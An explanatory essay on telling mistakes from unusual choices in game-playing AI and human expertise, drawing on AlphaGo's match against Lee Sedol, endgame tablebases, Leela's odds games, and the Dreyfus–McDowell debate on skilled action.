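# How to tell whether a learned game or decision system made a mistake or an unusual choice

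## Why can a surprising move not be judged from the move alone?

Learned game programs acquire their skill from human games or from playing against themselves, rather than from strategy rules written by a programmer. They overtook the best human Go players in 2016. They don't give reasons for their moves, and they occasionally choose one that no expert would, so people have to work out whether it was a mistake or merely unusual.

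The best-known case is move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. They played the game in Seoul on 10 March 2016. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players call this a shoulder hit and normally make it closer to the edge. Wei's *Chasm of comprehension* quotes a press report in which one commentator, a professional of the highest rank, calls it "a very strange move" and the other admits "I thought it was a mistake." Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply, and AlphaGo went on to win the game.

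The commentators saw an atypical move and inferred that it was a mistake. An atypical move is one that a stated reference group, usually human experts, would rarely choose. A mistake is a choice that is worse than an available alternative by a stated standard, such as the result under perfect play. A move can be either without being the other. Knowing how AlphaGo chooses its moves helps explain why it would play one so atypical.

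### How AlphaGo picks a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, after White receives compensation for moving second (7.5 points in this match). In chess, the aim is to trap the opposing king, and a game can also end in a draw. Neither game involves dice or hidden cards, so a move's worth depends entirely on what can follow it. But far too many positions can follow to check them all, as Go has about 10 to the power of 170 possible board configurations.

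AlphaGo chooses its moves using two neural networks and a search. The policy network gives each legal move a probability without looking ahead. The value network estimates the expected result from a given position. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes this second network as predicting the winner, not the margin, so a near-certain win by one point outranks a probable win by twenty. DeepMind trained the program first on human games and then by having it play against versions of itself.

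The search looks ahead through possible continuations, guided by both networks. Silver (2016) reported that the networks without the search played about as well as the best earlier programs, which simulated thousands of random games. With the search added, AlphaGo won 99.8 percent of its games against other programs.

The size of a search is counted in visits. On each visit the program follows one line of play from the current position, and at each step along the line it takes the move with the highest score on this formula:

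Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the move's visits so far, P is the probability that the policy gives the move, N is the number of visits the move has had, and c is a factor shared by all moves in that position. The second term is a bonus that steers early visits towards moves the policy favors and shrinks as N grows. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

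Suppose two moves look equally good, but the policy gives one 30 percent and the other 0.01 percent. The search will visit the first about 3,000 times before it tries the second once. To catch up, the unlikely move must then return clearly better results than its rival. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, therefore concludes that move 37 must have had a very high Q to overcome its very low P. Bailey inferred this from the algorithm, not from the program's logs, but it is hard to see how else the program could have chosen the move.

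### What "one in 10,000" measures

In its post after the match, which History of Information reproduces, DeepMind said move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human". A statement on Google Arts & Culture traces the figure to AlphaGo's own calculations. The figure is the output of AlphaGo's policy, which learned from human games, so it is a prediction about what people would play. It reflects the move's quality only indirectly, to the extent that good players tend to prefer good moves. It is also a little unclear which people the figure describes, because the human games in AlphaGo's original training set came from strong amateurs on an internet server, while the people who were surprised by move 37 were professionals.

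A move's rarity is still some evidence of a mistake. When AlphaGo made the move, there were about 325 empty points on the board, and a stone on most of them would have been both rare and bad. If a beginner had played on the fifth line, the commentators' first reaction would have been sensible. But AlphaGo's search chose the point despite its low probability, after comparing the results with those of more ordinary moves, so the move's rarity loses most of its value as evidence.

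Later analysis shows that the idea behind the move was sound, though AlphaGo's timing may have been slightly off. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) presents an analysis by KataGo, an open-source program considerably stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. KataGo would first have made one other exchange (a move and the opponent's answer to it) and then played the same shoulder hit.

In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), calls AlphaGo's move 37 decisive because, about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. The stone's usefulness in that game does not show that AlphaGo would have done worse without it, because a different move 37 would have led to a different game, with other stones in other useful places.

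### Move 78 and AlphaGo's replies

Three days later, in the fourth game, AlphaGo had held a strong position for the first half when Lee, playing White, made a surprising move of his own by wedging a stone into the center at move 78. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, Hassabis (2016) reports that commentators judged the move brilliant and AlphaGo's reply at move 79 a mistake. Lee won, and the move became known as "God's Touch". DeepMind's post gives move 78 the same probability as move 37, 1 in 10,000.

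The two moves were alike in everything a spectator could observe. They were equally rare, both astonished professionals, and both players won their games. Yet later engines evaluate them differently. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo plays on from AlphaGo's position after move 78 and keeps a comfortable lead. Some players suspected immediately that move 78 could be answered. On the day of the game, a contributor to the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016) asked whether the move, a wedge, would still work if Black answered at L10 instead of K10, where AlphaGo played.

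*Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move” with Leela Zero for analysis*, a hobbyist's experiment, supports the same conclusion but adds a complication. The experimenter gave Leela Zero, another open-source Go program, the position before move 78. In about 5 million simulated continuations, it never explored Lee's move, as the formula above would lead us to expect for a move with a tiny policy probability. The experimenter then put Lee's stone on the board and had two copies of the program play on. Black survived the wedge, and White did not win. But Leela Zero's first replies for Black matched AlphaGo's, including the one at move 79, and the two programs first chose different moves at move 83.

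This result deserves limited weight because it comes from one run with a small network, and the program playing White had just overlooked the key idea in the position. But if the result is right, move 79 did not yet lose the game, and the fatal errors came a little later than DeepMind placed them. The published KataGo analysis and the experiment agree on the main point that AlphaGo could have withstood the move itself and lost because of its replies.

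AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning dropped only several moves after it made a mistake. NPR's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports a message in which Hassabis said that AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79 and realized it only at move 87. He clarified that by "thought" and "realisation" he meant just the output of the value network, which was around 70 percent at move 79 and "dived" at move 87. In between, AlphaGo played moves 81, 83 and 85 with an estimate that was far too high. Anyone who used the drop to locate the mistake would have found move 87 and missed the earlier moves that caused it.

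AlphaGo then played a run of moves in game four that made no sense to the people watching. After move 37 in game two, they had learned to be careful about calling a strange move a mistake. According to the match report *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result*, commentators wondered whether these moves were mistakes or part of another strategy that would eventually work. They were mistakes, so it would have been wrong to trust them because move 37 had turned out well.

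### Typical or atypical, sound or unsound

The two distinctions can combine in any way, and the match contains an example of each combination. Several of the examples come from the fifth game, in which AlphaGo again played White. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of the program, annotated that game for DeepMind with two other professionals. The commentaries include the assessments that AlphaGo made during play (American Go E-Journal, 2016).

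| | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical** | AlphaGo's move 12, game five: a popular opening choice that led to a good position | Lee's move 43, game five: a natural-looking push that weakened his own stones |
| **Atypical** | AlphaGo's move 37, game two: the shoulder hit | AlphaGo's move 87, game four: the start of the collapse |

Move 12 placed a stone in direct contact with one of Lee's. In *Challenge Match*, Fan describes it as one of the most popular choices of the time. By move 26 AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances was 56 percent, and the veteran champion Nie Weiping also judged that the opening favored White.

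Lee's move 43 looked natural because nearly every commentary assumed that White had a sharp answer to the alternative. AlphaGo's analysis gave White a quieter answer and rated the alternative as better for Black than what happened in the game. Fan also gives a reason against the push that does not depend on the program. The push removed a liberty (an adjacent empty point, which stones need to avoid capture) from Lee's stones, which made White's cut at move 48 more severe.

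These verdicts rest on stronger programs, AlphaGo's own estimates or expert opinion. Any of these can be wrong, so none of the verdicts is a proof.

Lee's move 78 is not in the table because its quality depends on the standard used to judge it. It was plainly atypical, and a good reply defeats it. But if every move available to White lost against correct play, no alternative was better by that standard, and the move was not a mistake. Measured by its chances against the opponent he actually faced, it was superb.

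Whether a move is typical also depends on when it is judged. Hassabis quotes a professional who said, after game four, that players had begun to reconsider moves they used to regard as bad. Other AlphaGo games gave them more moves to reconsider. In one shown by DeepMind, the program had placed six stones along the second line, very close to the edge. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan assures readers that White's twentieth move in a game the program played against itself is not a misprint. Such moves stop being atypical as players copy them, but this doesn't change whether they are sound, because the positions and rules are the same.

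Surprise is even less reliable than rarity because it depends on what the observer expects of the player as well as of the move. In 1997 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to Deep Blue, an IBM program that relied on hand-built chess knowledge and brute calculation. In the second game he resigned a position that later analysis showed to be a draw. According to Wei, Kasparov explained that the computer had played so brilliantly that he assumed it had ruled out the drawing line, which it had not. Wei also repeats a legend that a programming glitch produced one of the moves that had unsettled him. Whether or not the legend is true, Kasparov gave up half a point because he respected moves he could not understand.

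The result of the game is of little use for judging a single move, even though it seems the most objective test. It depends on every later choice by both players. In game five, for example, AlphaGo was winning a fight on the left side around move 57, and live commentators had already found a strong continuation for White. AlphaGo instead played an exchange at move 58, after which its own group died. Hassabis later wrote that one early move in this game had seemed to be an error but may have been a new idea that worked.

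AlphaGo won, but the win doesn't show whether move 58 was a mistake or an unusual choice. About twenty moves later, Lee retreated to make a group safe when he could have pushed out into the center. Fan calls this a tremendous blunder and believes Lee would have avoided it nine times out of ten. AlphaGo may have won as much because of that retreat as because of move 58.

Fan checked the program's data and found that its estimated winning chances had barely changed at the exchange. He takes this as a sign that AlphaGo was not confused the way it had been in game four. His evidence includes move 60, an advantageous move at the bottom of the board that would have failed without the dead stones. The estimate was above 70 percent by move 68, but it had also been around 70 percent in game four, just when AlphaGo was making mistakes. Fan calls the exchange foolish by the standards of human players,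 who habitually look for the best move, and he allows that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game immediately.

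## What makes a move a mistake?

Fan called AlphaGo's exchange at move 58 foolish, although it barely changed the program's estimated chance of winning. Both assessments can be correct, because a player can lose a group of stones and many points without putting the win in doubt. People who disagree about whether a move was a mistake often agree about the position but judge the move by different standards.

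### The result under perfect play

The strictest standard is the perfect-play value of a position, which is the result if both sides play perfectly from there on. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, use it to define errors in chess. A move is a mistake if and only if it worsens the perfect-play value for the player who makes it. Chess has three results, so a player can go wrong in only three ways: by turning a win into a draw, a win into a loss, or a draw into a loss. (An illegal move is a separate matter, since it is no move in the game at all.)

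Backward induction finds the value of a position by working backward from the end of the game. Suppose White must choose between moves A, B and C, and the game ends after Black's reply. After A or B, Black has one reply that draws and one that loses. After C, Black has one reply that wins and one that loses.

Black moves last, so the calculation begins with Black's replies. A perfect Black player draws after A or B and wins after C, so A and B are each worth a draw to White, and C is worth a loss. A perfect White player chooses A or B, so the position is a draw. A and B preserve that value, but C is a mistake because it turns the draw into a loss.

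In a real game the endings are many more moves away, but the same method works backward from them, giving each position the best result available to the player whose turn it is. An endgame tablebase stores these results for every chess position with a small number of pieces. The program that builds it first marks all the checkmates. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until it can't mark any more positions, and those left over are draws.

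Anderson and colleagues used a table for up to six pieces. Seven-piece tables exist, but they take up more than a hundred terabytes, and for most chess positions nobody can compute the perfect-play value. The researchers could have graded many more moves with a strong chess engine. They decided against it because an engine may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result, which makes it hard to call the second move an error.

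Under this definition, no move in a lost position is a mistake, which is why Lee's move 78 may not have been one. Anderson and colleagues therefore left lost positions out of their data. Sadmine, Husna and Müller did the same in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, which compares two chess engines with tablebases. In any other position, at least one move preserves the value, and often many do. In a won position, for example, neither a move that forces checkmate at once nor one that delays it by thirty turns is a mistake. Positions with exactly one losing or spoiling move were common in the human games, as were positions with exactly one correct move.

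There are also no brilliant moves by this standard. Chess annotators mark bad moves with a question mark and very good ones with an exclamation mark. Jansen (1990), in *Problematic Positions and Speculative Play*, points out that only the question mark can be meaningful under perfect play, because a move can preserve or lower a position's value but never raise it.

Go with compensation of 7.5 points has no draws, so in every position one player has a win under perfect play, and only that player can make a mistake. After a player makes a mistake, the next one must be the opponent's. AlphaGo therefore lost a winning position only once between moves 79 and 87 of its fourth game against Lee, unless Lee made a mistake that gave the win back. If an earlier reply had already lost the game, move 87 was not a mistake by this standard, and neither were the baffling moves that followed, which were bad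 because they gave Lee so few chances to make a mistake.

### The result to expect from a fallible opponent

Players who are losing look for the move that the opponent is most likely to answer badly. We can apply the same idea to the small example above if we know how often this opponent picks the wrong reply. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

| White's move | Value under perfect play | Chance that Black errs and loses | White's expected score |
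|---|---|---|---|
| A | Draw | 5% | 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.525 |
| B | Draw | 40% | 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.70 |
| C | Loss | 80% | 0.20 × 0 + 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 |

Move C has the highest expected score but is the only mistake under perfect play. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge a "softer" notion of error that accounts for the opponent's difficulties. They allow that choosing the less challenging of two moves that both hold the draw, like A and B, could count as a kind of blunder. But they treat this as a refinement of the strict definition, for comparing moves of equal value. B would therefore rank above A, and C would still be a mistake.

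The case for C depends on Black missing the winning reply 80 percent of the time. If Black has studied the position and misses it only 60 percent of the time, C is worth 0.60 and B is the better move. Two judges who agree about everything on the board could still disagree about C because they differ on how likely Black is to miss the reply. The strict definition avoids this problem, but only by ignoring who is playing.

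Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, tried to keep both kinds of information. *A Theory of Evaluative Comments in Chess with a Note on Minimaxing* (Michie, 1981) gives each position a value under perfect play and also an "expected utility", the result to expect when the players are fallible. Michie uses both to explain annotators' comments on moves, such as "inaccuracy", "mistake" and "blunder". In the example, choosing A instead of B lowers the expected utility by 0.175 of a point but leaves the value under perfect play unchanged, which is roughly what people mean by an inaccuracy. Choosing C lowers one number and raises the other, and a single question mark can't show both changes.

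Peter Jansen, a computer scientist who worked on the chess machine Deep Thought, gave the name speculative play to choosing moves according to the opponent's likely errors. In a section titled "When is making mistakes beneficial?", Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, sets out a model of when it pays. One player knows the value of every position. The opponent makes an error with probability p, and the first player predicts whether an error is coming, with a prediction error rate of e. If a deliberate concession costs d and an opponent's error gives back D, speculative play does better than perfect play only when

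D / d > (p + e − 2ep)(1 − p − e + 2ep) / ((1 − 2e) × p × (1 − p))

If the predictions are always right, e is 0 and the right-hand side is 1, so the opponent's error only has to be larger than the concession. The requirement becomes impossible to meet as e approaches one half, where the prediction is no better than a coin toss. With imperfect predictions, the requirement also becomes impossible to meet when the opponent almost never errs or almost always errs. An opponent who always errs would err after the sound move too, so there is no reason to concede anything.

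Jansen applied the model to the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen can normally win, but the winning moves are hard for people to find, and the side with the rook tries to hold out for a draw. He measured an error by the number of moves it added to the win. In 24 games by masters and grandmasters, the side with the queen erred about once every three moves, and each error added an average of 2.24 moves. He put the prediction error very roughly at 15 to 40 percent. The formula allows a concession of about 1.5 moves if the prediction error is 15 percent, but only 0.4 if it is 40 percent, which in practice means none.

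The experiments fit this fairly well. An early program that could concede up to three moves did no better than one that picked at random among the optimal moves. With better settings, a program that used predictions of human errors led its opponents to make larger errors on average than a standard tablebase program did. None of its concessions was a mistake by the strict definition, because the side with the rook was already lost.

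Speculative play needs much less justification when two moves are equally good under perfect play. A player can choose between them based on the opponent's likely errors without giving up any theoretical value, so any prediction better than chance is an advantage. *Reference fallible endgame play* (Haworth, 2003) proposes a model of fallible players that can be used to choose between equally optimal endgame moves in this way.

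### Leela's games with missing pieces

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same principles as AlphaGo's successors, now plays speculatively against some of the best human players. Chess engines have been too strong for people for about twenty years, so Leela gives odds, starting without one or more of its pieces. In queen-for-knight odds, Leela gives up its queen and its human opponent only a knight. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, calls this a "resignable position" in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The position is surely lost, so Leela cannot make a mistake in the strict sense until its opponent makes one. Until then, Leela's moves are better or worse only in how difficult they make it for the human to win.

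The developers first handled this with a setting called contempt, which adjusts the evaluations as if Leela faced a much weaker opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gives a contempt value of 450 for its odds-playing programs. The developers later changed the network itself. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports training it on knight-odds games between the earlier configuration and an engine that imitated strong human play. The program then no longer needed contempt to capture how difficult a position was, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024). Its value estimate had in effect become an estimate of the result against a fallible human.

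This changes the moves Leela plays. A post on the chess site Lichess shows it retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, and notes that it avoids exchanges even when doing so objectively worsens its position. Exchanges simplify the game and make it easier for the player with extra material to win, but an engine that assumes perfect replies would still mark some of these retreats as errors. Kaufman describes Leela aiming for closed positions, with few open lines, where it is hard to see how to make progress without giving some material back.

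The results are good evidence that the approach works as a whole. The specialized network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match at knight odds, with 14 wins, 2 losses and 2 draws. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds. In the queen-for-knight challenge, titled players played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, an elite grandmaster, finished with more points than Leela, by 20 to 14, and he had a losing record on his first day.

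The same play is much less effective against an opponent with time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares games at rook odds under two time limits. Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz, mostly with three minutes each and two seconds added per move, but at 2321 with 90 minutes and 30 seconds added per move. Under the usual rating formula, that difference of about 600 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.97. The comparison is rough because there were only 31 slow games, and the opponents in them were far weaker than the grandmasters in the blitz games. Still, the drop is what one would expect if many of Leela's moves depend on the opponent overlooking something, and a retreat that is excellent in blitz may be a mistake in a slow game.

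Kaufman also mentions that participants in the challenge could draw fairly easily, because Leela would usually allow a repetition of moves while it was still far behind. Few wanted to, because the $300 prize went to the first player to win more games than he lost over a run of 30, and draws did little to help. Refusing a draw and then losing was a mistake if the participant wanted to score as well as possible in that game, but a more reasonable choice if he wanted to win the prize.

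### Winning, or winning by more

Go players face this question of aims in almost every game, because a Go game has both a winner and a margin. The strict definition can use either one, and the verdicts can differ. On a 7 by 7 board, for example, experts believe that perfect play gives Black 9 points more than White. If White receives 7.5 points of compensation, a move that cuts Black's lead on the board from 9 to 8 is a mistake by margin but not by result, because Black still wins by half a point. A move that cuts the lead to 7 is a mistake by both measures, because White then wins.

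Players call a move slack if it gives away points without endangering the win. Strong human players make such moves on purpose. Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, writes in American Go E-Journal's *Michael Redmond 9P on “Calculated Errors”* (2014) that top players who are 2.5 points ahead will sometimes choose a technically incorrect move to simplify the game. By his estimate, two or three of these moves together lose about one point, and anything that loses more is probably a "real" mistake.

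Redmond was responding to a chess article that reported that players make 60 to 90 percent more errors when half a pawn ahead or behind than when the game is even. The article treated these as real errors. Redmond accepts that this may be right for chess but thinks that in Go some would be calculated choices. If so, counting errors by margin would wrongly include careful moves by leading players.

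AlphaGo was trained only to win, not to win by a large margin. After AlphaGo's second win against Lee, Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) that this was why professionals had judged the games to be close. He argued that anyone who preferred another move to AlphaGo's should conclude that they had misjudged one of the two. He qualified this after AlphaGo lost the fourth game, adding that it probably mixed moves that only looked stupid with a few that "are actually stupid". If a system is trained only to win, giving up part of its lead is not enough to make a move a mistake, but the training objective does not show that the move helped the system win.

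A program may play slack moves because it gives up points for safety, as Redmond's professionals do, or because it can't tell good moves from bad ones. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, favor the second explanation for AlphaGo's endgame play. When the chance of winning is very high or very low, the program gives good and bad moves nearly the same estimate. This could also explain some of AlphaGo's strange moves in game four, after its estimated chance of winning had collapsed.

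Morandin and colleagues built a Go program, SAI, to correct the problem. Its network estimates the player's lead in points, α, and a second number, β, which is larger when the estimate of the lead is more certain. The chance of winning with x bonus points is then

1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

With a lead of 20 points and a β of 0.5, the chance of winning is 99.995 percent, and a move that wastes 5 points reduces it only to 99.945 percent. A search could easily miss such a small difference. If the program evaluates the same moves with 20 points subtracted from its score, the sound move gives a 50 percent chance and the wasteful one about 8 percent, so the waste becomes obvious.

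SAI can move its target partly or fully toward an even game. At the extreme, it plays as if the game were always balanced and goes for every available point. Morandin and colleagues report that it made fewer suboptimal moves than Leela Zero, but that setting the target too high during training seemed to weaken its play.

KataGo, the engine used for the later analyses of the Lee match, has a different remedy. As Morandin and colleagues describe it, KataGo maximizes a weighted sum of the chance of winning and a nonlinear function of the score. While the outcome is open, the chance of winning differs a good deal between moves and can dominate the choice. Once several moves are almost certain to win, the score decides between them. KataGo's objective therefore discourages slack moves, unlike AlphaGo's.

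Chess has no margin of victory, but a program can still waste time in a won position by shuffling its pieces, since every move that keeps the win is equally good by result. Leela's developers added an output to its network that estimates how many moves are left in the game. When the search's evaluation is close enough to a certain win or loss, it can use this estimate to prefer a shorter win or a longer defense. For the odds-playing programs, the developers set the threshold at 0.95, on a scale where 1 is a certain win. If game length counts as well as the result, thirty aimless moves in a won position are a fault, even though they all keep the win.

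### Games with hidden information

In principle, we can give every move in Go or chess a value. This doesn't work in games where players hide information from each other or choose at the same time. Good play in those games is usually randomized and follows a mixed strategy, which is a plan that assigns probabilities to actions.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each option a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent. A player who chooses rock half the time and the others a quarter of the time each loses an average of 0.25 points per round to an opponent who always plays paper. The second strategy is worse, but a single throw of rock doesn't show which strategy produced it.

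The Lichess post uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the risk in Leela's approach. Always throwing paper is the best response to someone who always throws rock, but a player who does so will start losing if the opponent switches to scissors.

Poker shows why the rest of the strategy matters even to the value of one bet. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and a player makes a final bet of 100, holding either a certain winner or a worthless hand. The opponent can fold, or can call by risking 100 chips to win 200. If a third of the player's bets are bluffs, calling earns the opponent

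1/3 × 200 − 2/3 × 100 = 0

and the opponent can gain nothing by calling more or less often. If two thirds are bluffs, each call earns 100 chips on average. If the player never bluffs, the opponent can safely fold every time, and the strong hands win nothing beyond the pot.

A player who loses 100 chips when an opponent calls a bluff may be following a perfect strategy or bluffing far too often. To tell which, a judge needs to know the player's probability of betting with each hand, or see enough hands to estimate those probabilities. Only some actions can be identified as mistakes without this information. Folding a hand that cannot lose is a mistake whatever the player does with other hands, because calling would earn more against every possible opponent.

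## Can skilled action be wrong when no rule is being followed?

A poker player who folds an unbeatable hand has made a mistake, even if he gave it no thought and had no rule in mind. We can tell this from the cards and the rules of poker. People also act skillfully where there is no such definite standard. A tailor narrows a lapel because it looks too wide, though he could not name a rule for its width. A grandmaster with two seconds left moves a knight, apparently before he has thought of a reason. The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John McDowell argued for years about what goes on in the mind of such an expert. Their dispute affects how we can describe the expert's mistakes and how much weight we should give his own sense of having acted well.

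### Rules that define a game and advice on playing it

Constitutive rules define a game, so an action that breaks one doesn't count as a move, even a bad one. If a chess player slides a bishop along a row, the players put it back and continue from the earlier position. Constitutive rules also define winning, so they determine the value of every position under perfect play.

A strategic norm is a standard of good play within the rules. In *Hubert Dreyfus*, White mentions the advice that a beginner at chess should castle (move the king to safety beside a rook) by the sixth move. Another norm is that beginners should exchange pieces whenever they capture more than they lose, counting a queen as nine points, a rook as five and so on. These norms describe what usually works, and an expert can be right to break one.

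The smothered mate is a well-known example of a good move that goes against a strategic norm. The attacker puts the queen right next to the enemy king, where only a rook can capture it. After the capture, the rook occupies the king's only escape square, and a knight gives checkmate. The queen move wins because the constitutive rules make checkmate the end of the game, even though the attacker has given up nine points for nothing by the beginner's count. AlphaGo's shoulder hit on the fifth line also went against a strategic norm, but the case for it rests on analysis by stronger programs rather than on a forced win.

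A chess player who follows no strategic norm has not necessarily done anything wrong, but the constitutive rules still apply to him. An experienced player no longer has to recall how a bishop moves, but he considers only legal moves, and any of them may turn a win into a draw. A chess move can therefore be a mistake regardless of what, if anything, the player was thinking.

Working back from the final result doesn't help much with tailoring, which has no equivalent of checkmate. Even in chess, we can't tell from a move's value whether the player failed at something he was able to do. To address both problems, we need to look more closely at how experts act.

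### Dreyfus's account of the expert

Dreyfus uses the term "skilled coping" for fluent expert action that responds to a situation without deliberation or rules. In *Intelligence without representation* (2002), he uses driving and chess to describe how an adult acquires a skill through instruction.

| Stage | What the chess player recognizes | How the player chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | The pieces and their point values | By rules that ignore the rest of the position |
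| Advanced beginner | Features learned from examples, such as a weakened king's side | By maxims that mention those features |
| Competent | More features than anyone could weigh | By adopting a plan and ignoring what doesn't bear on it |
| Proficient (a master) | The type of position and what to aim for | By calculating how to achieve the aim |
| Expert (an international master or grandmaster) | What to aim for and the move that achieves it | Immediately |

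A beginner who loses can blame the rules he was given, but a competent player has chosen the plan himself, so he feels responsible when it fails and feels his mistakes "in the pit of the stomach". Dreyfus thinks this involvement makes further progress possible. Good and bad experiences strengthen some responses and weaken others, until the player responds to the position directly and no longer needs the rules.

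Dreyfus cites an estimate that a master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position. The expert has divided the broad types into narrower ones that call for different moves. This suggests that an expert's mistake is to treat a position as one type when it is another, which he can do without misapplying any rule. For example, he might see an attack that has worked a hundred times and miss the one defending piece that makes this case different.

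Dreyfus explains how an action can aim at something when the person has no goal in mind by drawing on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher who wrote about perception and the body. Merleau-Ponty held that people tend toward a "maximal grip" on their situation. A visitor to a gallery steps back from a large painting and closer to a small one until he can see it best, without having a distance in mind. When the situation departs from its optimum, a person feels a tension and acts to relieve it. An expert tennis player feels his arm moving into position as the ball approaches, but could not say what the best angle for the racket would be.

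Dreyfus compares this to the children's game in which one player guides another by calling "hot" or "cold", except that here nobody knows where the hidden object is. To explain how this could work, he uses the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's theory that past successes and failures shape something like a landscape in the brain. A burst of activity tends to settle at the bottom of the nearest valley, as a ball would. Dreyfus suggests that the tennis player feels this pull as tension.

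Experts can still make mistakes when they aren't following rules. In *Response to McDowell*, Dreyfus (2007) describes skilled coping as a response to the situation "that can succeed or fail". He says experts don't need to monitor themselves, because their brains compare their performance with how things went in the past and send an "alarm signal" when something is going wrong. They start to pay attention to what they are doing only after that signal.

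### Does an instant move answer to reasons?

McDowell believes that reason plays a part in all human perception and action, including action without deliberation. Dreyfus attacked this view in 2005 as "the Myth of the Mental". In the passages that Dreyfus quotes, McDowell replies that Dreyfus misreads him by assuming that a mind at work must be detached from what the body is doing. McDowell thinks the mind can be at work within absorbed action.

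Speed chess became the test case in the debate between Dreyfus and McDowell. Dreyfus recalls a grandmaster who said that when he was very short of time, his arm sometimes made a move before he had taken in the position. McDowell claims that a chess master absorbed in a game still knows what he is doing and can give the reason for a move afterward, according to *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a 2013 book of essays about the debate. He says the baseball player Chuck Knoblauch likewise knew that he was throwing to first base to get a runner out.

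If McDowell is right, we can assess a fast move by asking the player for his reason. "I moved the knight to attack the queen" is a poor reason if the queen can take the knight.

Dreyfus answers that although people can step back and give reasons, it doesn't follow that this ability is at work when they don't. Gehrman and Schwenkler, in *Hubert Dreyfus on Practical and Embodied Intelligence*, mention one of Dreyfus's favorite examples, the basketball player Larry Bird, who said that he often passed the ball and only realized it a moment later. On this view, an expert's later explanation is a reconstruction, which may be sensible but doesn't describe what guided the action.

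The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks McDowell has not met this objection. The reason "to get him out" applies to almost any throw to first base, so it can't explain the details of a particular throw. Experts can also be sincerely wrong about what they do. Many cricket batsmen have believed, and strongly felt, that they keep their eye on the ball, but experiments show that they don't.

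But a player's explanation can be false without affecting whether his move was a mistake. Joseph Rouse, another contributor to the book, separates the question of whether concepts are actually at work in a performance from the question of whether it is appropriate to assess the performance by rational standards. White reports that Rouse thinks Dreyfus's views could challenge only accounts that answer the first question. Rouse therefore considers the two philosophers' main points compatible.

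The reviewer disagrees, accepting that Dreyfus would allow some assessment of expert action, but only a coarse one, because rational evaluation can't capture the fine sensitivities that produced the action. This is a good objection if the aim is to explain why the player moved as he did, but a weaker one if the aim is to grade the move. An endgame tablebase can grade a move from a blitz game exactly, even though it contains no information about the player. His reasons, if he had any, would help us find out how he went wrong.

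The two philosophers also have more in common than their exchange suggests. *McDowell and Dreyfus on unreflective action* (2010) finds that both stress bodily skill, discernment in particular situations and the possibilities for action that those situations offer. Neither needs to say that an action is right just because it was done without thought.

### The architect's discontent

A tailor judging whether a lapel is too wide has no equivalent of a tablebase to check. The philosopher Erik Rietveld discusses this kind of skill in *Situated normativity* (2008). The title refers to how people distinguish better from worse, or correct from incorrect, in a particular situation while acting without deliberation. For example, people in an elevator keep an appropriate distance from each other.

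Rietveld builds on examples from Ludwig Wittgenstein. An architect looks at the design of a door and keeps wanting it higher until it is right. A tailor sees that a lapel is too wide and cuts it narrower. Both act out of "directed discontent", a dissatisfaction that already points toward what to change. Klaassen, Rietveld and Topal (2009), in *Inviting complementary perspectives on situated normativity in everyday life*, distinguish this from judging, which is more detached and takes the form of a statement. The architect may show her appreciation of the door only in how she redraws it.

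Klaassen and colleagues find the same thing in a writer's search for the right word. The writer rejects one candidate after another until one satisfies him. They say the link between the right word and the end of his discontent is internal, meaning that the two belong together by their nature. They quote Wittgenstein's remark that the answer in such cases "is the one that satisfied you".

This comes close to saying that a choice is right if it feels right to the person making it, and for some purposes that is true. If an architect wants a studio name that pleases her, nobody else can tell her that the one she chose doesn't. But a writer may be satisfied with the sentence "the evidence mitigates against it" and still have used the wrong word, because the verb he needs is "militates".

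An action can be wrong even when it feels right to the person doing it. The appropriate distance to stand from others in an elevator varies between cultures, so a visitor can stand too close by local custom and feel entirely at ease. Lee Sedol's push at move 43 of his fifth game against AlphaGo may be an example from Go. It looked natural to nearly everyone, but it weakened his own stones.

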